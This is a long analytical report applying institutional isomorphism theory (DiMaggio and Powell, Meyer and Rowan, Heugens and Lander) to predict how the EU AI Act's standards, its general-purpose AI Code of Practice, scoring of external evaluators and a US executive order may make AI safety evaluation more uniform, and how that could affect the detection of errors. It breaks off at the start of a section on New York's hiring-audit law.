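# How regulation and professional norms could make AI safety evaluation more uniform, and what that would do to error detection

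## Why organisations grow alike, and how well the theory predicts it

AI safety evaluation is the planned testing of AI models to judge their risk of causing serious harm. It examines what a model can do, what it tends to do, or what a determined user can make it do. The evaluator may be the model's developer, a government institute or an outside organisation. Evaluators work in many different ways. Law, imitation and professional standards may make their practices more alike, which could help them find errors or make errors harder to find. It is also possible that only their paperwork would become more alike.

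Suppose three evaluators test how well the same model can break into computer networks. The developer gives the model several hundred written questions about hacking, and a program marks the answers. A government institute builds a small imitation of a company network and counts how many steps of an attack the model completes. An outside organisation has five security professionals use the model for a week and asks them how much it helped. The results are 70%, nine steps out of 20 and "some help", and it is hard to tell whether they agree.

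A year later, all three evaluators use the imitation network, with the same steps and scoring. Their results are now comparable, so a disagreement is informative and each evaluator can check the others' work. But all three miss whatever the network leaves out. If it contains no employees to deceive, none of them will learn how well the model deceives people.

### Alike in what?

Uniformity, in this report, means a fall in the variety of evaluation practice on some named dimension. The three evaluators above grew alike in their tasks and their scoring. They did not grow alike in who they are or what they publish. Practice can narrow on at least these dimensions:

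- the risks that evaluators cover, such as hacking, help with biological weapons, or deception of the people who oversee the model
- the tasks they set for each risk
- the tools, meaning the software that runs the model through a task and the aids the model may use
- the scoring, including who or what marks the answers
- the thresholds, meaning the results at which someone calls a risk high or has to act
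- the reporting: what goes into the published account, and in what form
- who does the testing

A change in one of these is weak evidence of a change in the others. Ten evaluators could use the same reporting template for ten unrelated tests. They could also agree on a list of risks but develop more tasks than ever to measure them.

### Three pressures towards sameness

Sociologists have studied this kind of narrowing for decades, mostly in schools, hospitals, companies and public bodies. Much of their work starts from DiMaggio and Powell's *The iron cage revisited* (1983, reprinted 2000). The title borrows an image from Max Weber, who held that market competition pushed organisations to adopt the same bureaucratic form. DiMaggio and Powell thought that the state and the professions had since taken over this role. They also argued that, paradoxically, managers' rational attempts to change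 their organisations make those organisations more alike.

DiMaggio and Powell studied the organisational field, which includes suppliers, customers and regulators as well as organisations that do similar work. For AI evaluation, that would mean developers, government institutes and outside evaluators, along with the people who fund them, regulate them and read their reports. Organisations in a field can grow alike because one way of working is better and competition eliminates the rest, which sociologists call competitive isomorphism. They can also grow alike for reasons other than efficiency, which is called institutional isomorphism. DiMaggio and Powell traced this second kind to three pressures.

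Coercive pressure comes from law, regulators and anyone who controls a resource that the organisation needs. A grant-giver who funds only applicants with a certain kind of accounts exerts it without giving an order. Mimetic pressure comes from uncertainty, because people who don't know what works copy someone who seems to know. A firm can copy deliberately, by hiring consultants to compare it with its rivals, or unintentionally, when new employees bring habits from their old jobs. Normative pressure comes from shared training, credentials, professional bodies and agreed good practice. When organisations recruit from the same few university programmes, their recruits share the same idea of how the work should be done.

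DiMaggio and Powell offered only a loose measure of how alike organisations become. Boxenbaum and Jonsson (2017) quote it in *Isomorphism, Diffusion and Decoupling*, a review of the research, as "the lessening in variance around some central dimension". Variance is the average squared distance from the mean. Suppose three evaluators spend 10, 50 and 90 hours on each risk, and two years later spend 45, 50 and 55. The average stays at 50 hours, but the variance drops from about 1,067 to about 17. The evaluators have become more alike without, on average, doing any more or less testing. Boxenbaum and Jonsson criticise the definition because it doesn't specify which dimension is central, so researchers have had to decide for themselves.

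DiMaggio and Powell proposed a dozen hypotheses, half about single organisations and half about whole fields. Several concern dependence. The more an organisation depends on another, the more it should come to resemble it. This effect should be stronger when the organisation gets its resources from few places, because the stronger party can then insist on its own practices. A field that depends on one source of support, or on several similar sources, should also be more uniform than a field with many. The same should be true of a field whose members deal extensively with the state.

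Other hypotheses concern uncertainty. When people cannot tell which methods will achieve their goals, or when the goals themselves are vague, they will model their organisation on those they perceive as successful, whether or not those organisations do better work. A whole field should also converge faster when its technology is uncertain or when it has only one or two well-known ways of working. These last two hypotheses concern the speed of convergence and don't predict how alike the field's members will eventually become.

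The remaining hypotheses are mostly about professions. An organisation should become more like others in its field if it relies on academic credentials in hiring, or if its managers are active in trade and professional associations. A field should become more uniform as it becomes more professional. It should also become more uniform as it becomes more structured, with members who deal with each other more, sort themselves into leaders and followers, have more information to handle, and increasingly see themselves as part of a common enterprise.

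AI evaluation seems to fit this list closely. Only a few developers build the most capable models, governments have taken an interest, and nobody can say exactly how a test result relates to what a model will do once millions of people use it. But DiMaggio and Powell warn that each of the processes can proceed without any evidence that it makes organisations more efficient, and that where conforming does help an organisation, the reason is often that others reward it for being similar. The spread of a testing method is therefore poor evidence that the method works.

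### Conformity on paper

Six years before that article, Meyer and Rowan's *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977) described how an organisation can conform while changing very little. It distinguishes an organisation's formal structure (its departments, programmes and written procedures, and the goals that connect them) from its daily work. Organisations adopt much of their formal structure because law, public opinion and the educational system treat it as proper. Doing so gains them legitimacy and resources, whether or not the new procedures achieve anything.

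The rules are general, so they may not suit particular cases, as when a government curriculum doesn't suit the pupils in the room. Rules from different sources also contradict one another. An organisation could refuse to conform, shut itself off from outsiders, admit openly that its structure doesn't fit its work, or promise reform, but Meyer and Rowan argue that each of these loses it support. Organisations instead decouple, which means they adopt the required form on paper and leave the work as it was. Managers delegate the work to professionals without looking too closely, keep goals vague, and avoid collecting figures on results. Meyer and Rowan's examples are hospitals that count treatments instead of cures and schools that play down measures of achievement. Organisations in the same industry can therefore have much the same formal structure but differ widely in what they do.

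This arrangement depends on trust. People inside and outside the organisation have to assume that everyone is acting competently and in good faith, and inspection puts that assumption in doubt. Meyer and Rowan therefore expected such organisations to minimise inspection and evaluation or turn them into ceremony. Boxenbaum and Jonsson infer that an organisation which has decoupled will try to avoid scrutiny or, failing that, to control how it happens. In AI safety evaluation, the activity that might become ceremonial is itself an inspection. A developer could run every evaluation that a policy lists and publish all the results, but still release the model on the date it had already chosen.

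Some organisations are more prone to this than others. Meyer and Rowan describe a range in which survival depends on efficiency where technology is routine and customers can judge the product, and increasingly on conformity where methods are ambiguous and results are hard to appraise. They point out that buyers and governments can inspect a car and discredit it in law, but that a high school graduate is much harder to discredit. A safety evaluation seems closer to the graduate, because when an evaluator reports finding no dangerous ability, a reader cannot readily tell whether the search was thorough or feeble.

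Decoupling can also be temporary. Boxenbaum and Jonsson review a 1992 study by Lauren Edelman of American laws on equal treatment in employment. Employers responded by changing their formal structures and later changed their practice as well, although they had considerable influence over what counted as compliance. Someone who looked only at the early years would have seen changes only on paper and concluded that the laws had failed.

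### The size of the effect

The broadest evidence on these ideas comes from a meta-analysis, which pools the results of many studies. In *Testing the Strength of the Iron Cage*, Heugens and Lander (2007) gathered 234 correlations from 51 studies. A correlation is a number from −1 to 1 that measures how closely two things vary together, with 0 meaning no straight-line relation. Heugens and Lander adjusted the correlations for chance variation in the samples and for imprecise measurement, both of which distort them.

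| Relationship | Effect sizes | Mean correlation | Range that holds 80% of the true correlations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coercive pressure and sameness | 56 | .07 | −.16 to .30 |
| Mimetic pressure and sameness | 89 | .09 | .04 to .13 |
| Normative pressure and sameness | 39 | .10 | −.09 to .28 |
| Sameness and benefits to the organisation | 50 | .23 | −.12 to .58 |

All four average correlations are above zero by more than chance would explain, so DiMaggio and Powell were right about the direction, but the correlations are small. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one thing that goes along with variation in the other. That share is about 1% for normative pressure and about 0.5% for coercive pressure. If the correlation is .10 and both quantities follow a bell curve, about 53% of organisations under more than the typical amount of pressure will conform more than the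 typical organisation does, compared with 47% of those under less. Knowing only the pressure on an organisation would therefore make a forecast of its conformity slightly better than chance.

The last column matters as much as the averages because it shows how much the true correlation varies between settings once Heugens and Lander have removed chance variation. For coercive pressure, the range runs from clearly negative to moderately positive. If the correlations follow a bell curve, more coercion goes with less similarity between organisations in about a third of settings. The effect of imitation is small and positive in nearly all settings. Heugens and Lander also call imitation the strongest of the three pressures, but the average for normative pressure in their table is slightly higher. The consistency of the imitation effect partly reflects the data, since about 6.2 million of the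 roughly 6.4 million observations behind it come from studies of a single kind of copying, in which organisations do what large numbers of others already do.

Heugens and Lander separate sameness in policies from sameness in formal structure. Dependence on someone else's resources has a correlation of .21 with sameness in policies and almost none with sameness in structure; for the influence of the state, the figures are .13 and .02. Reliance on academic credentials has the largest correlation with sameness in policies, .31, but this comes from only seven effect sizes, and the true average could plausibly be anywhere from .09 to .53. For membership of professional networks, the correlation is .08. Among the forms of imitation, the correlation with sameness in policies is .08 for copying what many others do, .07 for copying large or successful organisations, and only .01 for copying a practice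 because it turned out well for others. If anything similar holds for AI, a test will spread because many evaluators already use it, and its record of catching dangerous models will have little effect on whether others adopt it.

Correlations this small are almost useless for predicting what one organisation will do, and little better for a small field. Detecting a correlation of .10 reliably with the usual statistical test takes about 780 organisations, and AI evaluation has nowhere near that many. The figures are still compatible with a strong effect of a particular law, because a correlation across organisations can reflect a pressure only if some face more of it than others. If a rule applies equally to every developer and every developer obeys, they may become much more alike while the correlation stays at zero. The meta-analysis therefore gives grounds to doubt forecasts that conformity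 will be greater where pressure is greater, but not to think that binding rules have no effect. Testing that requires comparing the same organisations before and after a rule is introduced.

Heugens and Lander found that the effects the theory predicts were smaller in studies that tracked organisations for years than in those that compared them at a single moment. They suggest that organisations may grow alike in episodes and drift apart afterwards. Effects were larger in more recent publications, and they suspect this is because results against a theory are harder to publish once it is established. Effects were smaller in private organisations than in public ones, and smaller in American organisations than in those elsewhere. Since many leading AI developers are private American companies, the pooled averages may overstate the effect on them.

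The correlation between sameness and benefits, at .23, is the largest of the four. Symbolic benefits include public endorsement and reputation scores, while substantive ones include a higher stock market valuation and lower compliance costs. In 2007 Heugens and Lander wrote that sameness does more for symbolic benefits, but their table shows the opposite, with .18 for symbolic and .24 for substantive. The symbolic effect is more consistent, though. It is positive across nearly all settings, while the substantive effect ranges from −.15 to .63. The journal version, *Structure! agency! (and other quarrels)* (Heugens and Lander, 2009), called the influence of social structure on organisations weak and concluded that conforming improves both symbolic and substantive performance. This later conclusion fits the 2007 figures better than the earlier wording did. An evaluator that adopts the common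 method can therefore expect some reward for it. These benefits are close to irrelevant to error detection, because reputation and share price do not measure whether an evaluator found what was wrong with a model.

A deeper weakness in the evidence, which Boxenbaum and Jonsson point out, is that only a minority of studies measure sameness at all. Most measure whether a practice spread, on the assumption that organisations which adopt the same practice become alike. Results from the studies that did measure sameness vary by setting. American schools were more alike at the higher levels of administration than at the lower levels, closer to the classroom, and college textbooks were more alike in physics than in sociology. Boxenbaum and Jonsson conclude that after three decades of research it was still hard to tell how much support the basic proposition had.

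### When organisations grow apart

*Exploring the limits of the new institutionalism* (Kraatz and Zajac, 1996) followed 631 American liberal arts colleges from 1971 to 1986 and found that they became less alike. The theory should have held easily here, because the colleges were small and private, their staff shared a training and a strong sense of what such a college is for, and they had a few famous institutions to copy. Yet many added professional and vocational courses, against the norms of their field, and in general they did not copy their most prestigious counterparts. Changes in what students wanted, together with differences in the local economy and population, predicted which colleges would change. Enrolment and survival did not suffer at the colleges that broke the norms, and often they improved. The colleges had paying customers whose wishes were changing and differed from place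 to place, and that outweighed the professional norm. Evaluators of AI face a similar pressure, because the models they test change every few months, and a method that was standard last year may stop giving useful results.

Whether organisations seem to have grown more alike can depend on whether we measure compliance or convergence. Compliance means that an organisation moves in the direction someone demands, while convergence means that organisations move closer to each other. *Escape from the iron cage?* (Ashworth, Boyne and Delbridge, 2009) examined changes in 101 English public organisations between 2001 and 2004, and found substantial evidence of compliance but much less of convergence.

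The number of evaluators that comply with a new rule doesn't show whether they have become more alike. In the earlier example, three evaluators spend 10, 50 and 90 hours on each risk. If a regulator calls for more thorough testing and they increase their hours to 30, 70 and 110, all three have complied, but the variance is still about 1,067. They could also become more alike without a rule, by all adopting a test that a leading developer uses but no regulator asked for.

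Ashworth and colleagues also found that the pressures affected the organisations' strategies and culture more than their structures and processes. This is consistent with the larger correlations for policies that Heugens and Lander report. It fits rather poorly with the simplest version of decoupling, in which structure conforms first and everything else stays the same. I wouldn't put much weight on this, because a policy can exist only on paper.

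The most general objection comes from the sociologist Jens Beckert. His *Institutional Isomorphism Revisited* (2010) adds competition to the three pressures and gives cases in which each of the four made institutions more alike, and cases in which it kept them different or drove them apart. Most of the examples are states, but Beckert holds that the reasoning also applies to organisations. For example, after the Second World War the United States used its power to impose democratic reforms on Germany and Japan. Colonial powers had no less power over their colonies, but they used it to maintain institutions quite unlike those at home because they had no interest in making the two alike. Shared professional training helped bring American antitrust law to Germany, where it passed in 1957. Yet in the nineteenth century France, Britain and the United States started from similar positions and developed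 different railway policies, because policymakers in each country thought in terms of their own regulatory tradition.

In Beckert's account, imitation depends on whether people regard the model being copied as legitimate. In the early twentieth century, German lawmakers rejected a British-style estate tax because it was foreign, and gave little weight to the revenue it might raise. The effect of competition depends on the market. Firms that sell interchangeable products and compete on cost converge on the cheapest way of working, while firms that can differentiate their products look for a niche that no one else occupies. Outside evaluators might do either, selling the cheapest version of a test that everybody has to run or building a reputation on a test that nobody else offers.

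Beckert argues that sameness is favoured by a strong outside power, professionals who share a way of thinking across borders, models that those affected accept as legitimate, and competition on cost. Difference is favoured by powerful defenders of the existing rules, institutions that work only in combination with neighbouring ones, and power-holders who prefer difference. He admits that these conditions are still vague. This is a serious weakness, because a pressure that can explain both sameness and difference predicts neither unless someone specifies beforehand which conditions hold. DiMaggio and Powell's own camp has moved some way towards accepting that institutions have varied effects. In slides for a talk about the pair's article, Powell (2023) listed symbolic conformity and outright non-conformity alongside homogeneity as effects of institutions.

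### What a prediction about AI evaluation has to specify

The prediction that AI evaluation will become more standardised is too vague to be useful. It gives no date and could refer to any of seven dimensions, so something will confirm it. A fair prediction has to specify the dimension and apply to the work evaluators actually do. Their reports show whether two evaluators cover the same risks, but may not show whether they set the same tasks, with the same tools and the same scoring. Research on decoupling gives good reason to expect that the reports will converge before the tests do, or without the tests converging.

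A prediction that evaluations will become more uniform also has to state a period. The employers Edelman studied changed their practice some time after their paperwork, so a short period could miss the real change. If Heugens and Lander are right that organisations grow alike in episodes, a field may become more uniform for three years and less uniform over the next three, and a measurement across all six could show no change.

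The hardest part of testing the theory is finding a comparison, because a fall in variance does not show what caused it. Evaluators may all adopt a test because a regulator requires it, because the best-known developer uses it, or because it is plainly better than what they had, which need not involve any institutional pressure. Separating these explanations requires evaluators or risks that the pressure does not reach. For example, if European law leads developers to test for one danger in a prescribed way and leaves another danger alone, the theory could predict that between the start of 2027 and the end of 2029, the variety of tasks evaluators use will fall more for the regulated danger than for the unregulated one. If both fall equally, the law was probably not the cause. If the published descriptions become less varied but an auditor finds that the test files have not, the evaluators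 have decoupled what they report from what they do. If variety falls for neither danger, DiMaggio and Powell's hypotheses have failed in a setting that should have suited them, as they did with the colleges.

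## How regulation presses evaluators towards common methods

The European Union's AI Act, published in July 2024, puts coercive pressure on AI testing through two tracks. One covers high-risk AI systems, which are products and services with sensitive uses. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives examples such as software that sorts job applications, scores exams or helps with robot-assisted surgery. The other covers general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, the Act's category for the most capable general models. Only the first track involves conformity assessment, the procedure that shows a product meets legal requirements before it goes on sale. The three evaluators with their imitation company network would be working on the second track.

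### From legal requirement to conformity assessment

The Act sets general requirements for high-risk systems, covering matters such as accuracy, robustness and human oversight. A provider (the Act's word for the company that puts a system on the market) cannot work out from them which tests to run. Harmonised standards are supposed to supply that detail. These are European technical standards requested by the European Commission, and following them can serve as proof of meeting a law.

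The European Commission's *General FAQ* on AI standards describes how these standards are made. The Commission sends a request to CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations. The AI request covers ten areas, including risk management, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity and quality management. A joint committee, JTC 21, then writes the standards. Its members are experts from industry, academia and wider society who join through their national standards bodies. Commission officials attend the meetings but don't draft. Once CEN and CENELEC publish a standard, the Commission checks it against the Act and, if satisfied, lists it in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette.

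The listing gives the standard its legal effect, the presumption of conformity. Under Article 40 of the AI Act, a system that conforms to a listed standard counts as meeting the requirements that the standard covers. An authority that disagrees has to prove that the system does not meet them.

The provider must then pass the conformity assessment. Article 43, in the European Commission's online text, sets out two main procedures for this. In internal control (Annex VI of the Act), the provider assesses its own system. In the other procedure (Annex VII), a notified body examines the provider's quality management and technical documentation. A notified body is an organisation that an EU state has authorised to carry out such assessments. The procedure depends on what the system is for, and sometimes on whether the provider has followed the standards.

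### What it costs to depart from a voluntary standard

No provider has to follow a harmonised standard. The price of not following one varies a good deal:

| Kind of system | Provider follows the standards in full | Provider departs from them |
|---|---|---|
| Biometric systems, such as face recognition | Chooses between self-assessment and a notified body | Must use a notified body |
| Other sensitive uses that the Act lists in Annex III, such as hiring and education | Assesses itself, with the presumption | Assesses itself, without the presumption |
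| AI in products that have their own EU safety law | Can avoid outside assessment if the product's law allows it | Loses that option |

In the first and third rows, a provider can also keep the option of self-assessment by following common specifications, which are rules the Commission can write itself when standards are missing.

Suppose a future accuracy standard prescribes a test with evenly lit photographs. A company that makes software for recognising faces in a crowd has its own test, filmed in dim corridors, which it thinks is better. If the company runs both tests, it loses only the cost of the extra one. If it runs only its own, it has applied only part of the standard, so it must pay a notified body to assess the software, persuade that body that an unfamiliar test is good enough, and wait for the decision. A competitor that uses the prescribed test can assess its own software and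 start selling it.

The presumption therefore discourages providers from replacing the standard test far more than from adding to it. An added test can still catch errors that the standard one misses, but it brings no legal benefit, so a provider short of time or money will probably drop it first.

The pressure is weaker for hiring software and most other listed uses. The provider assesses its own compliance whatever method it uses, and following the standard only affects who bears the burden of proof if an authority objects. The Commission can later move these uses to outside assessment, but it must first consider how well self-assessment has worked and whether notified bodies have enough capacity.

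### Late standards, mostly about process

CEN and CENELEC were due to deliver the standards by April 2025. They missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025, according to a European Parliament research note, *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026. The EU then delayed the rules for high-risk AI through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which has been in force since 27 July 2026. The rules for the uses listed in Annex III were due to apply from 2 August 2026 and will now apply from 2 December 2027. The rules for high-risk AI in products with their own safety law will apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. The regulation's preamble attributes the delay to missing standards and to national authorities that were not ready.

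The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo, in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), calls the changes more cosmetic than real and thinks the EU has only given itself more time. But that time matters for uniformity. If the rules had applied in August 2026, thousands of providers might have worked out their own ways of complying before any standard existed, and some would have been reluctant to give them up.

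Some other changes in the Omnibus favour common methods, while others work against them. The Commission must now request standards that let a manufacturer satisfy the AI Act and its product's own safety law together, which should make testing under the two laws more alike. But the Commission can no longer impose a single template for providers' plans for monitoring their systems after sale, and will publish a voluntary one instead. Machinery has moved almost entirely out of the AI Act, and the Commission has to write equivalent AI requirements into machinery law by August 2028. Evaluation will probably end up more uniform within industries than between them.

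As of October 2026, the Act had only one harmonised standard, EN 18286:2026, which covers quality management. The Commission announced its listing on 19 October, as Ingenieros.es reported in *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*. A quality management standard concerns how a company organises and documents its work, so two providers could follow it and still measure accuracy in different ways. ISO/IEC 42001, an existing international standard on managing AI, is not a substitute, because the Commission considers its goals and definitions out of line with the Act.

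The drafts include standards on risk management, logging, transparency, human oversight and cybersecurity, according to a fact sheet from Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site. Most of these titles suggest procedures or features that a system must have. The clear exception is prEN 18281, a draft on evaluation methods for accurate computer vision. Another JTC 21 document, on conformity assessment, covers only the process of assessing and of finding gaps, according to iTeh Standards' *CEN/CLC/JTC 21* catalogue. Titles are weak evidence, and a standard on robustness or cybersecurity may contain very specific tests. But JTC 21's output so far will standardise how companies manage and report their work well before it standardises their tests.

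To make up for delays, CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided that a draft can skip its final vote if it does well at the Enquiry, the stage at which national members and other interested parties comment. JTC 21 will address their comments in the next version. CEN and CENELEC could therefore publish a standard containing a weak test even after someone pointed out the weakness at the Enquiry. Unless the Commission catches the problem in its own review, every provider that wants the presumption of conformity has a reason to use the weak test until the revision appears.

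Outsiders also find it difficult to follow how these texts come about. Slides published by the Council of the EU describe a task group that helps affected groups take part, and AI Office staff who continually assess the drafts. But in November 2026 the European Ombudsman still called for more openness in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

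If the remaining standards are still missing in December 2027 and the Commission has not written common specifications in their place, every provider of a biometric system will have to use a notified body. Providers may generally choose which one, and each body would have to judge accuracy and robustness without a common text. Testing might therefore remain as varied as before, even though the rules would apply in full.

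### A code in place of a standard

The AI Act's *Article 55* sets the main testing duty for developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk. Paragraph 1(a) requires them to evaluate the model "in accordance with standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". They must include and document adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave. The rest of paragraph 1 requires them to assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft and attack. They do not have to pass a conformity assessment before release, and no notified body is involved.

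The two halves of that phrase conflict. "Standardised" suggests tests that many evaluators share and that stay the same long enough to compare results, while "state of the art" suggests tests that change whenever someone finds a better one, which in this field may be every few months. A developer can therefore cite the phrase to justify either keeping last year's shared test or replacing it.

Article 40 extends the presumption of conformity to general-purpose models, so a developer that met a harmonised standard would be presumed to comply with the legal requirements the standard covers. But according to the European Parliament's note, the Commission had not requested such a standard by October 2026. Until one exists, developers can show compliance by following a code of practice. Those that follow neither a code nor a standard have to demonstrate "alternative adequate means", which the Commission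 then assesses. The Commission presents its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as a practical tool comparable to a standard, but following it does not give developers the presumption of conformity. A developer that signs the Code gets a clearer idea of what the Commission expects, but the Commission can still find that it has broken the law.

The Code requires a lot of testing but does not specify which tests to use. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), signatories must evaluate what a model can do, how it tends to behave and what effects it has. They can use methods such as question sets, tasks, standard benchmarks, simulations, adversarial testing and studies of how much the model helps people. They must also do some open-ended testing to look for abilities that nobody anticipated.

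The Code affects the dimensions from the first section unevenly. The risks covered should vary less between developers, because an appendix names some that every signatory has to consider. Reporting should also vary less, because each signatory has to write down its safety framework and, before releasing a model, send a report on it to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. Developers still largely choose their own tasks, tools and scoring. They also largely choose their own thresholds, since each signatory sets its own risk tiers and only has to justify them and leave a margin for error.

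The requirement for open-ended testing is unusual in that it pushes evaluators away from common methods. It is also easy to meet formally without much testing, since a developer could just have two employees chat with the model for an afternoon.

Signatories must also give enough independent evaluators free access to a model's most advanced versions, including versions with few safety restrictions, as part of monitoring it after release. They must publish how they select evaluators, and may not retaliate against those who test and publish in good faith. They can normally delay publication of the evaluators' findings by no more than 30 business days. This should help detect errors, because outsiders with different methods can examine the same model and publish what they find.

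Developers can avoid some of this work if a model is similar to one that already counts as safe. They don't have to give outsiders access to a new model if they make an equally safe one available, and they don't have to publish summaries of their safety documents for a model that qualifies as "similarly safe or safer". This saves effort when a new version barely differs from the last, but the judgement about the new model may then rest on tests of the old one. If those tests missed a dangerous ability, the new model may have it too, and fewer people will be looking for it.

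### Enforcement without a fixed method

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents under Article 91 of the Act, run its own evaluations under Article 92 and request corrective measures under Article 93 (Martino Lena, 2026, *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*). Models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents in November.

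Martino Lena objects that the AI Office has to enforce these rules using definitions it has little power over. Developers still largely decide what "safe" means, which evaluation is conclusive and when to stop testing. Martino Lena proposes a public taxonomy, a common list of such decisions that would make each developer's choices visible. Reporting would become more uniform, but developers could still choose their own methods. Of the options for this track, it looks the least likely to harm error detection, because an outsider could see where a developer stopped testing and continue from there.

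The Commission could still make methods more uniform in two ways. The first is through an implementing act, a form of secondary legislation. In May 2025 the Commission told EU lawmakers that a network of evaluators had peer-reviewed model evaluations to inform such an act. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI providers see EU network of model evaluators peer-review external evaluations* that the act would set out how developers must evaluate their models. It would affect tasks and scoring far more directly than the Code does. The second is through the Commission's own evaluations. If the AI Office uses a particular test in an investigation, every developer that hears about it has a reason to run that test before release, even if no rule requires it.

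### Scoring the outside evaluators

The AI Office is also developing requirements for external evaluators. It presented them to experts from 19 organisations at an online workshop on 15 July 2026, and its report followed on 21 October. According to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, the aim is to develop a system for scoring evaluators on qualification and independence, and to publish at least parts of it. Evaluators should know the field in which a danger arises, be skilled at evaluation, and be free from the developer's managerial, financial and operational influence. Participants were broadly positive but raised some concerns, and asked for clearer criteria on financial and management independence. The AI Office says its views may change.

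A score for qualification would probably favour organisations with a long record. Under its call for participants (2026), the AI Office selected attendees for the July workshop partly for their experience with in-depth evaluations, such as studies of how much a model helps people with a task, or tests that examine a model's internal workings. The score may use different criteria. But if the criteria are similar, new organisations start at a disadvantage, and established ones have had a chance to comment on how the AI Office will judge newcomers.

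Organisations that publish their work would also do well, because scorers can read it. Many evaluators sign confidentiality agreements, so scorers may not be able to see their best work. The AI Office raises this problem in its *Call for participants* of 27 November 2026, for a workshop on embedded evaluations, in which outsiders receive employee-like access to a developer over a long period. The Office asks how non-public work should count, whether public qualification tiers would be useful, and who should award them.

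Choosing evaluators for their independence would often favour different organisations than choosing them for their experience. Evaluators gain experience by working on advanced models, and developers control access to those models, so the most experienced evaluators may have the closest ties to the companies they test. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that members of the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, are tied to the industry through wealthy funders, their foundations and staff who move between the two. Bak-Coleman finds that the Forum's own rules on independence do not cover recent employment, pending job offers or donors' undisclosed stakes in AI companies. The rules also cannot deal with an evaluator who writes a more favourable report in the hope of being invited back.

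The weighting would therefore matter a great deal. Suppose an established evaluator scores 9 out of 10 for qualification and 5 for independence, while a university group funded by public grants scores 4 and 9. If the two criteria count equally, the established evaluator wins 7 to 6.5. If independence counts for 60%, the university group wins 7 to 6.6. If the independence score ignored job offers and hopes of future access, the established evaluator's 5 could rise to 8, and it would win under either weighting.

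Such a score could well improve evaluation without prescribing its method. As the AI Office describes it, the score covers evaluators' skills and independence, and leaves them free to choose their tests. Skilled evaluators are more likely to notice that a standard test has stopped working and to invent another, and independent ones can report the result without worrying about their next contract. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, lists "methodological independence" as something external assessors can offer. Assessors who lack the skill to design their own tests would offer little of it, so a minimum standard of competence might even increase the variety of methods.

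This case is weaker if the scorer recognises competence by familiar kinds of work. If evaluators get marks for having studied how much a model helps novices, those who haven't will run such a study, and the same few kinds of study will spread. The larger risk is probably that work becomes concentrated among a few evaluators. Suppose ten developers use eight outside organisations, then all hire from the top three once the scores appear. Each of the three may be better than the average of the eight, but the developers now rely on three sets of habits instead of eight. A danger that all three overlook therefore has fewer chances of being found, even though nobody has told them how to test.

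### One government tester

A US executive order of June 2026 calls for a voluntary framework that gives the federal government access to leading models before their release. This could make evaluation more uniform even without a written standard, because, as DiMaggio and Powell described, organizations that depend on a single source of support tend to become alike. If developers come to depend on the government's good opinion, each has a reason to find out what government testers look for and to run the same tests first.

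How far regulation pushes developers towards common methods depends on what they can learn about the government's tests. If the government publishes its tests, developers can copy the tasks and the scoring. If it tells them only that a model was too helpful with poisons, they will all focus on poisons but may test for that kind of help in different ways. If it says nothing, they have to prepare for anything, so their tests may remain varied. However, secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking the government's tests.

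A voluntary framework puts little pressure on a developer that can refuse without consequences. If the developer would lose government contracts or face a delayed release by refusing, the framework works much like a legal requirement, except that there is no text to consult or to challenge in court.

A single government testing team could replace a bad test in a week, whereas the first harmonised standard for the AI Act took more than three years from request to listing. But gaps in the team's tests are harder for outsiders to see than gaps in a standard. The Center for Democracy and Technology, an American civil society group, warns in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* that a badly designed system of outside assessment could miss the most consequential ways AI causes harm. If every developer prepares for the same team's tests, they are all likely to miss the problems that team misses.

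This kind of dependence could also arise in Europe, now that the Commission can run its own evaluations. In Europe, however, developers also have a Code they can read, and it gives outside evaluators a recognised role.

### What to expect by the end of 2029

On the high-risk track, providers' documentation will probably become more alike before their tests do. Computer vision allows a fairly clean check because it is the only area where a draft standard is plainly about evaluation methods. If that standard covers face recognition and the Commission lists it by the end of 2027, a researcher could compare the test plans and quality management descriptions that 20 face recognition providers and 20 hiring software providers used in 2026 with those they use in 2029. The descriptions should have become more alike in both groups, while the tests should have become more alike mainly in face recognition.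 The prediction is wrong if tests of hiring software converge just as much, or if tests of face recognition stay as varied as they were. Because face recognition providers also face the threat of assessment by a notified body, a positive result could not separate the effect of that threat from the effect of the standard's content.

The prediction for general-purpose models with systemic risk assumes that the AI Office publishes scores for external evaluators by the end of 2027, and that no harmonised standard or binding rule on method appears before 2030. In that case, the three busiest outside evaluators should carry out a larger share of the external evaluations of Code signatories' models in 2029 than in 2026. The tasks that outside evaluators set for a given risk should also become more alike, and faster than the tasks in developers' own tests, which the score does not cover. The AI Office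 could check this from the model reports it receives, provided that they describe the tasks in enough detail. If the share of the top three stays level or falls, the score has not concentrated the work. If it rises but outside evaluators' tasks remain as varied, the worry about concentration was misplaced, because a few organisations can dominate the market without making its methods alike.

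## Rules that have already fixed how AI is tested

Nobody can check those predictions for several years, but a few rules about testing AI are old enough to have had effects. New York City has required audits of hiring software since 2023. China published detailed requirements for testing generative AI in 2024 and made them a national standard in 2025. By then, British financial firms were fitting AI into a heavily regulated risk management system. These cases differ from tests for hacking or biological weapons, but in each one a rule came first and testers had to respond to it.

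### New York's impact ratio

The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) covers software that scores, ranks or sorts job applicants and weighs heavily in the decision. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year and the employer has posted a summary of the results online. The audit must cover the tool's effect on people of different sexes, races and ethnicities, and auditors may test more. A rule that the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection adopted in 2023 sets out the calculations.

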